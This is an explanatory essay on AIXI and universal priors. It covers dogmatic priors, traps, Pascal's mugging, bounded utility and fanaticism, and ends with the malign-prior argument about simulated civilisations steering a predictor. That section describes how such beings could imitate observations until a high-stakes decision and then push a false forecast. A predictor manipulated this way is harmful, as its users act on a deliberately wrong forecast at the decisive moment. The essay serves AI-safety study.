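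Leike adds a bad prior for AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that considers only policies formally proven to achieve at least the value they report. The prior uses a reference machine that also searches for a contradiction in the proof system and would produce a nonsensical value if it found one. If the system is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But any proof that a policy achieves the value it reports would also prove the system consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore never finds a policy it is allowed to use.

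### Measures of quality that any policy can pass

The intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 does not reliably rank a dogmatic AIXI below a sensible one, because the ranking depends on the prior the measure uses. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and scores a policy by summing its expected reward over every computable world, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI maximises this same sum, so it gets the highest possible score if the test uses the agent's own prior. Leike and Hutter show that the score can fall almost anywhere if the priors differ. Some computable policies score very close to the minimum, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior for one of them imitates it and scores about as badly.

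One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the test. Suppose 99% of the test's weight is on a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven (a reward of 1 forever). AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Similarly, every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some test. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since it depends on the choice of machine.

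*Pareto optimality* doesn't use weights, but it still doesn't avoid the problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but so does every other policy in the class of all computable worlds.

To see why, suppose that some policy π isn't Pareto optimal. Then a rival policy does at least as well in every world and strictly better in some world, so after some history the two act differently while rewards still count. Now consider a world that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is π's and 0 forever if it is the rival's. This world is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. π does better than the rival in this world, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter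 call such worlds π's buddies, because for any rival that might dominate π, there is one in which π does better. Leike extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

A policy of walking into walls is Pareto optimal because the class contains a world that rewards it and punishes all other behavior. We could give such worlds less weight, but then whether a policy counts as optimal would again depend on the prior.

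### Traps defeat every learner

The worlds in these proofs harm the agent because they contain traps, which are a problem for all learners, Bayesian or not. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the simplest example, a pair of worlds. In one, going left on the first step leads to heaven and going right leads to hell, and in the other the directions are reversed. Before its first step, the agent sees no evidence of which world it is in.

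An agent's *regret* in a world is the difference between the reward of the best policy for that world and that of the agent's own. If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret, as a share of the maximum, is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so it is at least one half in at least one of them. Flipping a coin gives a regret of one half in both worlds, while always picking the same side gives zero in one and the maximum in the other. No method of learning can improve on this, because the outcome is fixed before the agent has anything to learn from.

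Learning theorists call a class of worlds *learnable* if some family of policies makes regret approach zero in every world of the class as the agent becomes more patient. No class that contains the heaven-and-hell pair is learnable, and that includes the class of all computable worlds. How an agent should act when there may be traps is an open question both in classical learning theory and in infra-Bayesianism, a newer theory that works with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

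Without traps, the prior matters much less. In a casino where each slot machine has fixed odds, a bad choice wastes one pull of the lever. A gambler can mostly play the machine that has paid best so far, try the others more and more rarely, and end up with very little regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a theorem that, for any countable learnable class, an agent that maximises expected value will learn if it is patient enough and gives every world in the class some positive weight, however small. A lopsided prior then only slows learning.

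A dogmatic prior can keep a very patient agent from testing a threat only if the class of environments it covers contains traps, but the real world doesn't have to contain any. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get stuck on one slot machine in an ordinary casino as long as the machine pays something. The agent stays because its prior includes worlds where switching machines is fatal, even though no machine in the casino is dangerous.

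Patience matters because a long punishment deters an agent as well as an eternal one if the agent doesn't look beyond it. Leike discusses worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can always reach any state from any other. A Bayesian agent whose prior contains only such worlds eventually acts optimally if its horizon keeps growing. If the horizon is bounded, a prior much like the dogmatic one can still trap the agent.

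These guarantees again assume that the true world is in the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that chooses between two actions, one less desirable than the other. Neither action affects what it observes. Its observations spell out a promise in Morse code that it will get a long run of good observations if it takes the less desirable action until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the good observations do not follow. A new message contains an apology for the lie and a similar promise for a later turn. With a suitable prior, the agent keeps complying for a substantial part of its expected lifespan. It tests and refutes each promise, but the next promise is a different hypothesis, and the agent's class contains no world in which every promise is false.

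The prior in this example is contrived. Under the Solomonoff distribution, a world where the messages are true shouldn't have much more weight than one where the agent gets the reward for doing the opposite.

### Whether the result depends on a rigged machine

A dogmatic prior also looks contrived. Someone has to choose π and ε, then design a machine on which the threatening version of the world is simpler than the plain one, by six or seven bits if ε is 0.01. In an ordinary programming language, the threatening version would be longer because the punishment would need an extra clause. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors should count as unnatural. A common language with nothing odd built into it would probably give each threat very little weight, but this is an intuition, not a theorem.

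It is harder to say exactly what the cheat is. The indifference machine fails the usual requirement that interpreters be short, because running ordinary programs on it takes about m extra bits for a lifetime of m steps.

By the same test, the dogmatic machine can look quite normal. Leike and Hutter calculate that running ordinary programs on it takes −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 for ε = 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which takes few bits if π is "do nothing". Seven extra bits lead a predictor of a deterministic sequence to make at most about seven more wrong guesses, but they can lead AIXI to do nothing for as long as doing nothing brings a little reward. This is why no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's actions, and why the search for a natural machine matters much more for agents than for predictors.

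Telling the agent to disregard improbable worlds wouldn't help here either. The threat has a weight of 99%, so any rule that discards improbable worlds would first remove the ones without the threat.

The agent's reasoning is sound. Someone who is 99% sure that leaving the path means ruin is right to stay on it, and nobody should test whether a fall from a cliff is survivable. The agent avoids its forbidden actions for the same reason that a sensible person avoids the edge. The two cases differ in how much weight the danger deserves. The prior has to supply that weight, and a prior that gives some weight to every computable world can still be a terrible guide to action.

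Laurent Orseau proved that under every universal prior, however natural the machine, there is a computable world in which AIXI eventually settles for half the reward it could have. Leike's short version of the proof uses a world with a safe action, which always gives a reward of ½, and an exploratory action, which leads to a long stretch without reward. If AIXI explored forever, its estimate of its future reward would become accurate, so it would have to be close to zero at the start of each stretch. But this world always keeps at least its prior weight w, and AIXI could get ½ there by playing safe, so the estimate can't fall below w/2. AIXI must therefore eventually stop exploring.

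A second world is identical up to that point, but in it the exploratory action gives the full reward from then on. AIXI has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it keeps playing safe. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. It can occur without punishment or lopsided weights. The bound on how much reward a small threat can take away applied only to the agent's own estimate, and here the estimate is wrong. AIXI calculates that exploring again would lose more reward than it gains, when it would actually double its reward.

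## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it can expect to lose only a little by ignoring an improbable threat, and it obeys only if it expects to lose even less by obeying. Many people's values have no such upper limit. Someone may think, for example, that saving two million lives is twice as good as saving one million, and so on without end. A world with almost no weight can determine what an agent with such values does, if enough is at stake there.

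### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The stranger's number has four arrows and is larger still.

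The stranger is almost certainly lying. For his story to be true, our world would have to be a simulation, run from a universe that has room for far larger simulations, and he would have to be in contact with whoever runs it. A program for all this is much longer than one would guess from the English sentence, so its weight is very small, but not nearly small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky suggests a probability written as a decimal point, then enough zeros to fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction hardly changes it, so an agent that multiplies stakes by probabilities pays the stranger.

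The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009) as a dialogue with smaller numbers. The victim, Pascal, has ten livres in his wallet. They are worth one happy day to him, and he values every further happy day equally. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of keeping a promise, so the mugger offers to pay back 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion of having them and keeping any promise he makes, however generous. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is now 100 happy days, and his wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over.

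Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied that Pascal's credence should fall as the promise grows, and noted that the mugger never objects when Pascal reasons this way about money. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how fast the credence should fall, and under the Solomonoff distribution it falls too slowly to offset the growing promise.

### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

The Solomonoff distribution penalises a world for the length of its program, but not for its size or running time. Suppose that a world where the mugger's promise is true takes 100 bits to describe, and that 10^40 units of value are at stake in it. Its weight is 2^(−100), about 8 in 10^31, so it adds

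2^(−100) · 10^40 ≈ 7.9 · 10^9

to the expected value of paying, or about 8 billion units. If utility were limited to a range from 0 to 1, the same promise could add at most 2^(−100). It would then affect the decision only if the agent's other reasons were balanced to about thirty decimal places.

One hundred bits may be too few for such an elaborate world. At 133 bits, the promise would be worth less than one unit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, accepts this reply when the stakes are small enough. He would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of running our universe, which is enough to deal with Bostrom's mugger. But the program has to be longer if the stake is larger:

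| Stake | Program length at which the promise is worth about one unit |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 bits |
| 10^40 | 133 bits |
| 10^100 | 332 bits |
| 10^400 | 1,329 bits |
| 10^(10^100), a googolplex | 3.3 · 10^100 bits |

Raising the stake from 10^40 to 10^400 multiplies it by 10^360 but adds perhaps ten bits to the program, which divides the program's weight by about a thousand. Even a stake of a googolplex takes far fewer than 10^100 bits to describe, because the number can be written as 10^(10^100).

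The problem arises even without a mugger, a point Yudkowsky later regretted not making clear. A universal prior gives some weight to worlds where 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on whether the agent turns left. It gives only a little less to worlds where many more lives are at stake, so the terms in the expected-utility sum can keep growing. Forecasts don't have this problem, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. Each world can therefore add at most its own weight to a forecast.

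### Why the sum does not converge

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the sum has no value. In his setting, an agent feeds numbers into an unknown device and gets numbers back. It has tried finitely many inputs, and its prior gives positive weight to every computable function that fits the results. The theorem has two conditions:

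- Each hypothesis has at least a certain positive weight that one can compute from its program. The Solomonoff distribution meets this condition, because a program L bits long gives its hypothesis a weight of at least 2^(−L).
- The agent's utility depends on the device's output, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit. Any computable utility function without bounds meets this condition.

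Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge.

The proof starts with a list of all programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs for the untried input. B is related to the *Busy Beaver* function, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Each program is then given a twin that reproduces all the results the agent has already seen. For the untried input, the twin runs the original program and outputs something whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in magnitude as the number the original produced.

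A fixed recipe turns programs into twins, so there is a computable function q(n) such that each of the first n twins has weight at least 1/q(n). One of those twins has utility at least B(n) in absolute value. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many terms of the sum have size at least 1, so the sum can't converge. Expected utilities always converge when the utility function is bounded, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

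More evidence doesn't help, because the twins agree with any finite record. A harsher penalty for complexity doesn't help either if it is computable from the program. Suppose we order the programs by length, shortest first, and give the i-th a weight of 2^(−i). A program of L bits then has a weight of roughly 2^(−2^L), far less than Solomonoff's 2^(−L), but the sum still diverges.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the theorem to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. Utility here is a function of the agent's entire infinite sequence of percepts. The theorem requires a computable procedure that reads the beginning of a sequence and gives a lower bound on its utility, whatever comes later. These lower bounds must have no upper limit across the possible continuations of the agent's history. The expected utility of every policy is then either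 undefined or infinite. If losses are unlimited in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Expected utility therefore gives such an agent no reason to prefer paying the mugger to refusing him.

### Observations and people

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the assumption that the Solomonoff distribution has *heavy tails* (roughly, that the probability of a stake above N shrinks more slowly than 1/N). The distribution assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, not to states of the world. It has no variable for the number of people alive, and the programs behind it can have any internal structure, so one has to specify which quantity has the heavy tails.

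If utility depends on percepts, this is easy. Suppose a screen will show the agent a number, and the agent's utility is that number. The probability of N is at least 2^(−K(N)), up to a constant factor. For 3↑↑↑↑3, this is enormously larger than 1/N, so the tails are heavy and de Blanc's theorem applies. But de Blanc calls the dependence of utility on percepts perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like caring about one's perceptions of family and friends instead of about them. The mugger's victims live outside our universe, and such an agent wouldn't care about them unless their fate showed up in its percepts.

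An agent that cares about people needs a rule for counting the people a program simulates. Two programs can print the same observations while one simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 people and the other simulates none. The difference doesn't matter for prediction. De Blanc's theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about people, although he thinks his argument may extend to some other kinds of utility function. Any natural counting rule would probably produce heavy tails again, since a short program can repeat a simulation 3↑↑↑↑3 times, but proving this would require specifying the rule first.

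### Opposite promises

An easy reply is that for every world where paying saves lives, there is another where it causes deaths, so the two cancel. This works fairly well against Pascal's original wager, where belief in God brings an infinite reward. One can imagine many rival gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and infinite rewards are easy to treat as equal.

Finite stakes cancel only if the opposing weights are almost exactly equal. In the example with 10^40 units, the weights must agree to about one part in 8 billion to leave less than one unit. If "kills them unless paid" is one bit shorter than "kills them if paid", it has twice the weight, and about 4 billion units remain.

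The mugger's words also keep the opposing possibilities from balancing. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that typing QWERTYUIOP could just as well cause countless deaths in some outer world, but that this is no reason to avoid typing it. Another replied that the mugger has at least said what he will do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. This is doubtful for self-declared wizards, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if his statement were no evidence either way.

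### A penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested correcting the probabilities themselves, which *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses along with other remedies. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. If each person's fate depends on only a few others, then at most about one person in X can hold the fate of X people. An agent that doesn't yet know who it is should therefore give itself a probability of about 1/X of being in that position. Multiplying this by the X lives at stake gives about one life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. In the earlier example, if the units are lives, the promise is now worth 8 · 10^(−31) of a life instead of 8 billion lives.

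The prior must also keep its penalty for complexity. If every X had a probability of 1/X, each would contribute one expected life and the sum would still be infinite. With both penalties, each world contributes roughly its Solomonoff weight, and those weights have a finite sum. This doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorem, which assumes a minimum weight that one can compute from the program. Here the weight also depends on how many people the program produces, which no general procedure can compute.

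In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects that no evidence could then convince the agent. Suppose a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and when the agent refuses, he tears open the sky to reveal himself at the controls of a computer. An agent that started at one in a googolplex would need over 10^100 bits of evidence, but human eyes deliver about a million bits a second. The chance that its neurons randomly rearranged themselves to produce a false experience is also greater than one in a googolplex. The agent can therefore believe that the sky has opened but still can't believe that the mugger would save a googolplex lives.

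The objection also affects science. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, so the agent has to reject them. It gives them some weight, but as with the zero-prior problem, no evidence it could ever collect would be enough to make it accept them.

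A partial answer is that the agent's actions can respond to evidence even though its beliefs barely move. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/X to 10^9/X. Multiplying by the X lives at stake gives a billion expected lives, so the agent pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever. The agent behaves reasonably, but its state of mind is strange.

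The penalty causes less trouble in a universe of the size we observe. Yudkowsky supposes that about 10^80 centuries of life could depend on the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^(−68). Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, and looking around the room provides far more. Infinite universes are harder because everyone in them could affect X people, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out. In 2013 Yudkowsky knew of no better prior than one with both penalties, but he still considered the problem open.

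### Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent could instead keep its prior and ignore any probability below some threshold, such as 10^(−20). *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that this may be principled, because very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. One common defence of maximising expected value, that gains and losses average out over many bets, doesn't apply to the mugger's offer. If an agent had accepted a promise with a 2^(−100) probability of being kept every second since the Big Bang, its chance of having been paid at least once would be about one in three trillion.

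A simple threshold is easy to exploit, however. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a man who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die and pay him a penny on any number from 1 to 19, while on a 20 he must pay the friend a ruinous sum. His rule ignores the chance of a 20, so he keeps playing until he rolls one and has to pay. The friend can exploit a lower threshold in the same way by using a die with more sides.

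It is also unclear which probabilities to compare with the threshold. A complete description of our world surely takes more than 67 bits, so a threshold of 10^(−20) for individual worlds would discard the real one. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes the same problem for outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold as a single outcome, but one can divide it into many slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold.

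Their repair is *tail discounting*, in which the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. The results are still strange near the threshold. If the chance of creating 10^80 lives is one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance, two trillionths of a percent higher, of creating a single life.

According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting tiny probabilities protects against Pascal's mugging, but argues that it doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

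### What a ceiling on utility costs

De Blanc suggests that the simplest approach may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees that expected utilities converge. But a bound alone doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy. For example, suppose first pressing a button at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it gives 0. Utility is bounded, but waiting one more step before pressing is always better, so no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to general utility functions, requires them to be continuous as well as bounded.

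Someone also has to choose the bound. If it is U units, a promise with probability p can still be worth up to p · U, so a bound of 10^40 would not have helped in the earlier example. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the concern that with a low bound, an immortal agent would eventually have all the pleasure that adds to its utility and then sit still until it starved. This concern applies if utility can reach the bound. If utility only approaches the bound, the agent can always gain more, though the remaining gains keep shrinking.

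Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has some unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man's ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has a probability below 10^(−21) of working, and he dies that night.

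A theory is *reckless* if it accepts every trade and prefers the final ticket to the first. It would give up any sure payoff for any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough payoff. A theory is *timid* if at some point it refuses a trade, however much the devil adds to the payoff. The only other option is to deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper bound and timid if it has one.

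Many philosophers call recklessness *fanaticism*, and some defend it. Riley Harris's *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* illustrates the view with a donor who has £1,500. The donor could spend it on mosquito nets, which would probably save a life, or on a project to simulate brains, which is probably physically impossible but might allow valuable life to continue indefinitely. The fanatic chooses the second option if it has the higher expected value.

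Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism must decline attractive trades, and must either inconsistently rank lotteries that share the same structure or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that no choice affects, such as those in ancient Egypt. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, disputes this argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism.

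Recklessness has serious problems of its own. The *St Petersburg gamble* pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Given two independent gambles of this kind, a reckless agent would trade any result of the first for a chance to play the second, even though neither gamble is better than the other. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, without assuming expected utility. They also show that, under weak assumptions, reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff, as in Pascal's original wager.

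A ceiling avoids these problems, but it makes the value of an action depend on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could be nearly worthless because things had gone very well in distant galaxies long ago. An agent with such a ceiling can also be extremely averse to risk. Suppose a coin toss gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and that 10^10 happy years is close to the ceiling. The agent would refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years if this added one second to the misery.

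A bounded agent may even act on improbable worlds. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe an equally happy past, with a tiny chance that an earlier generation forged them to hide a terrible one. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false. A bounded agent may choose the second policy even though the records are almost certainly true, because if they are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that the first policy adds almost nothing.

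## Hypothetical worlds whose inhabitants try to steer the agent

Bounding utility limits how much any one world can matter, but it doesn't change the agent's forecasts. Some imaginary imperatives arise because the inhabitants of a hypothetical world skew those forecasts, so the problem affects even a predictor that has no rewards and takes no actions.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes such a predictor. People give it a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They act on the human's predicted conclusions without waiting the year, so anyone who can influence the prediction can influence their actions.

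In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano made the *malign-prior argument* that the Solomonoff distribution would be unsafe to use for important decisions. He thought that if anyone did so, most of the weight would probably go to simulated civilisations that were deliberately producing bits to match the observations.

### The argument step by step

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expanded the argument and added examples. It has four premises:

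1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings arise.
2. Some of these beings want influence over other worlds and realise that they could get it through someone who uses the Solomonoff distribution.
3. They can make part of their world spell out that user's observations correctly until an important decision, and then spell out whatever serves their goals.
4. The program that runs their world and prints that part of it is shorter than the *honest hypothesis*, which simulates the user's own world and prints what the user's sensor records.

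If all four are true, these beings control most of the forecast when the decision comes.

Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours, may satisfy the first premise. The Solomonoff distribution doesn't penalise long running times, so a short program can run such a world until life evolves, spreads and works out the laws it lives under.

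If another universe is simpler than ours and its inhabitants simulate ours, the shortest program that predicts what someone on Earth will type next may be one that runs their universe. Xu compares this to an awkward version of the programming language Python, in which one has to type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to use the one command that runs ordinary Python, and write the rest in ordinary Python.

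A program that simulates a world must also specify an *output channel*, the part of the world to print. In the Game of Life, this could be one cell, read at regular intervals. In Xu's example, a program simulates our own universe and, starting in 2100, every hour prints a 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron. This program is too long to have much weight, but beings who understood their own physics could look for channels with short descriptions, such as cells close to the ones that were on at the start. They could also use many channels at once.

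### Counting the bits

Whether the rival program is shorter depends on what each program has to specify. The program that models the user's world must specify that world's laws and where in it the sensor's bits appear. Specifying the location may take many bits, because it means singling out one camera on one planet in an entire universe.

The rival program needs its own laws and an output channel. It doesn't need to contain the user's laws or the location of the camera, because the inhabitants can find these by simulating other worlds. But they have to choose one target among all the predictions they would like to influence. If there are 2^78 equally attractive targets, the chance that they choose this user is 2^(−78), which has the same effect as 78 extra bits of program. The figures in this table are invented:

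| What the program has to settle | Honest hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 150 bits | 120 bits |
| Location of the sensor, or output channel | 100 bits | 40 bits |
| Choice of target | none | 78 bits |
| Inhabitants act in only 1% of cases | none | 7 bits |
| Total | 250 bits | 245 bits |

The rival's weight is 2^(−245) and the honest program's is 2^(−250), so the rival is favored by 2^5, or 32 to 1, and has 97% of their combined weight. These odds stay the same as long as both programs print what the sensor records, just as obedience left the odds unchanged under the dogmatic prior. If the honest program then prints a 1 at the important decision and the rival prints a 0, the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 3%.

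The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the output channel took 50 bits instead of 40, the honest program would lead by 5 bits, and the rival would have 3% of the weight instead of 97%.

The 7 bits in the table come from a way for the inhabitants to save resources. Suppose they let a random event decide whether to go ahead, and act in only one case out of a hundred. The weight of a program is the probability that coin flips produce it, and now the flips must also produce the rare event. This divides the weight by 100, which is equivalent to adding log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the program's length, rounded up to 7 in the table. If the inhabitants always acted, their lead would be 12 bits and their share of the weight 99.98%. By acting in 1% of cases, they keep a share of 97% and use a hundredth of the resources on average.

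In the malign-prior argument, a program needs no extra code to predict well and then mislead. The program contains only a world and a channel, and the world's inhabitants decide for themselves to predict well and when to stop. A program would have to be longer than one that simply predicts well if it contained a rule for when to switch, such as "print ones until step n, then a zero".

The error bound still holds, but here it allows the predictor 250 wrong guesses, and one of them may come at the decision that matters most. Christiano agrees that the bound protects a user whose decisions are all low-stakes, because the rivals lose weight whenever they do harm. The bound gives little protection if a single wrong forecast can cause a catastrophe, since the rivals can forecast correctly until then.

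### How much of this is proved

The definition of the Solomonoff distribution converts a difference in program length, measured in bits, into prior odds, and Bayes' rule keeps those odds fixed as long as the hypotheses make the same forecasts. Mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so anything a computer could simulate can be produced from some starting pattern. But nobody has proved that a short pattern leads to intelligent life. All the program lengths are estimates, and people disagree about whether the inhabitants would want to steer the agent and whether they could.

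Xu based an estimate on contests to write the Game of Life in as little code as possible. The winning programs take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu added 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the output channel to reach perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gave 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Christiano's original guess was lower, as he found it plausible that such civilisations start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits.

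The inhabitants get some of these bits back because they can concentrate on users who have something to offer them, rather than trying to predict everything. People in this debate call this the *anthropic update*. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the inhabitants' world is simple, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, far less than 128.

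The rest of the saving has to come from the observations, which show that the user's world contains observers who are using the Solomonoff distribution to make an important decision. Xu estimates this information at a megabyte or more, but concedes that the reasoning is somewhat backwards. Only the part that the honest program has to encode and the inhabitants can get with fewer bits counts as a saving, and no one knows how much of the megabyte that is.

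In the argument's favor, it requires only one world that is simple enough and has inhabitants interested in steering the agent. Even if most civilisations were too complex or uninterested, that would not make the distribution safe.

### Whether the inhabitants could find the channel

Michael Cohen, who works on the theory of AIXI-like agents, wrote a detailed reply to Christiano, objecting mainly that the inhabitants can't know how their world affects the program's output. The program writes its output to a tape that it never reads, so nothing in the simulated world depends on the tape's contents. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally long one prints a 0 there. A place that looks special to the inhabitants therefore needn't have anything to do with the output, and even if it did, they wouldn't know which signal to send.

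Christiano replied that they don't need to know. Suppose a user's camera has recorded the sequence x, and the inhabitants want the user to predict a 1 next. They send out x followed by a 1 as a series of high-energy photons, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round will print x with every bit reversed. This doesn't match the camera's record, which rules the program out long before the decision. The remaining programs read the code as intended and go on to print a 1.

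Most ways of reading a world would still miss the signal, but Christiano compares it with the camera, whose builders gave no thought to what a short program might read. For illustration, he supposes that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all ways of reading a world would pick out the camera, while 2^(−600) would pick out the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The numbers are arbitrary, but people who design a signal to be easy to find seem likely to do better than people who aren't trying.

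Cohen also doubted that the inhabitants would want to mislead anyone. If they believe that someone is simulating them because their world's output has been accurate, a false output could end the simulation, so most of them would presumably prefer to carry on as usual. Christiano considers this argument a metaphysical mistake, because the same inhabitants live in infinitely many programs that print different parts of their world.

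Cohen's most interesting objection is that a program could make the anthropic update directly. It would search through worlds for data that important decisions depend on, and print that data without involving any civilisation that might later turn on the user. He estimated the cost of each route:

| Step | Cohen's estimate | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life arises | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before then | 18 bits | 10–30 |
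| The inhabitants correctly guess a channel they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data that matters to others | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total through a civilisation | 96 bits | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The direct search leads by 66 bits, or odds of about 7 · 10^19 to 1. During the discussion, Cohen lowered his estimate for the channel to 25 bits, which still leaves a lead of 51 bits. But his ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. The route through a civilisation takes 47 bits at the low end of every range, while the direct search takes 100 bits at the high end of its range.

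Christiano pointed out that allotting 20 bits to the inhabitants' two decisions implies that only one civilisation in a million would try this, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also thought that searching for important data would be harder than searching for a conspicuous pattern that civilisations could produce on purpose. Cohen guessed that the two searches differ by only 8 to 15 bits. By the end, they agreed on much of the structure but not on the constants, and no existing calculation could settle the difference.

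Another obstacle Xu discusses is that the simplest channels start at the beginning of time, before anyone exists to control them. But the honest program also has to start reading late, when the camera is switched on, and a late start time can have a short description, as many large numbers do. A channel might also carry bits faster than the inhabitants can compute forecasts, but they could compute first and broadcast later. Finally, civilisations with opposite goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that a hundred of them could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each would expect a hundredth of the influence, which could still be worthwhile if the resources at stake are vast enough.

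Another objection, from *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), is that the argument works only if understanding the Solomonoff distribution well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This makes a gap plausible but doesn't show that one exists here. The inhabitants live in computable worlds, so they can't calculate M and have to predict its behavior by some method that takes less computing power.

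### A predictor that does not expect to run on a computer

It is also unclear whether this is an error. If the right way to weigh hypotheses implies that we are probably in a simulation whose operators will intervene, perhaps we should believe it. Wyeth held this view until several conversations at a conference convinced him that the Solomonoff distribution has a blind spot that others could exploit (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025).

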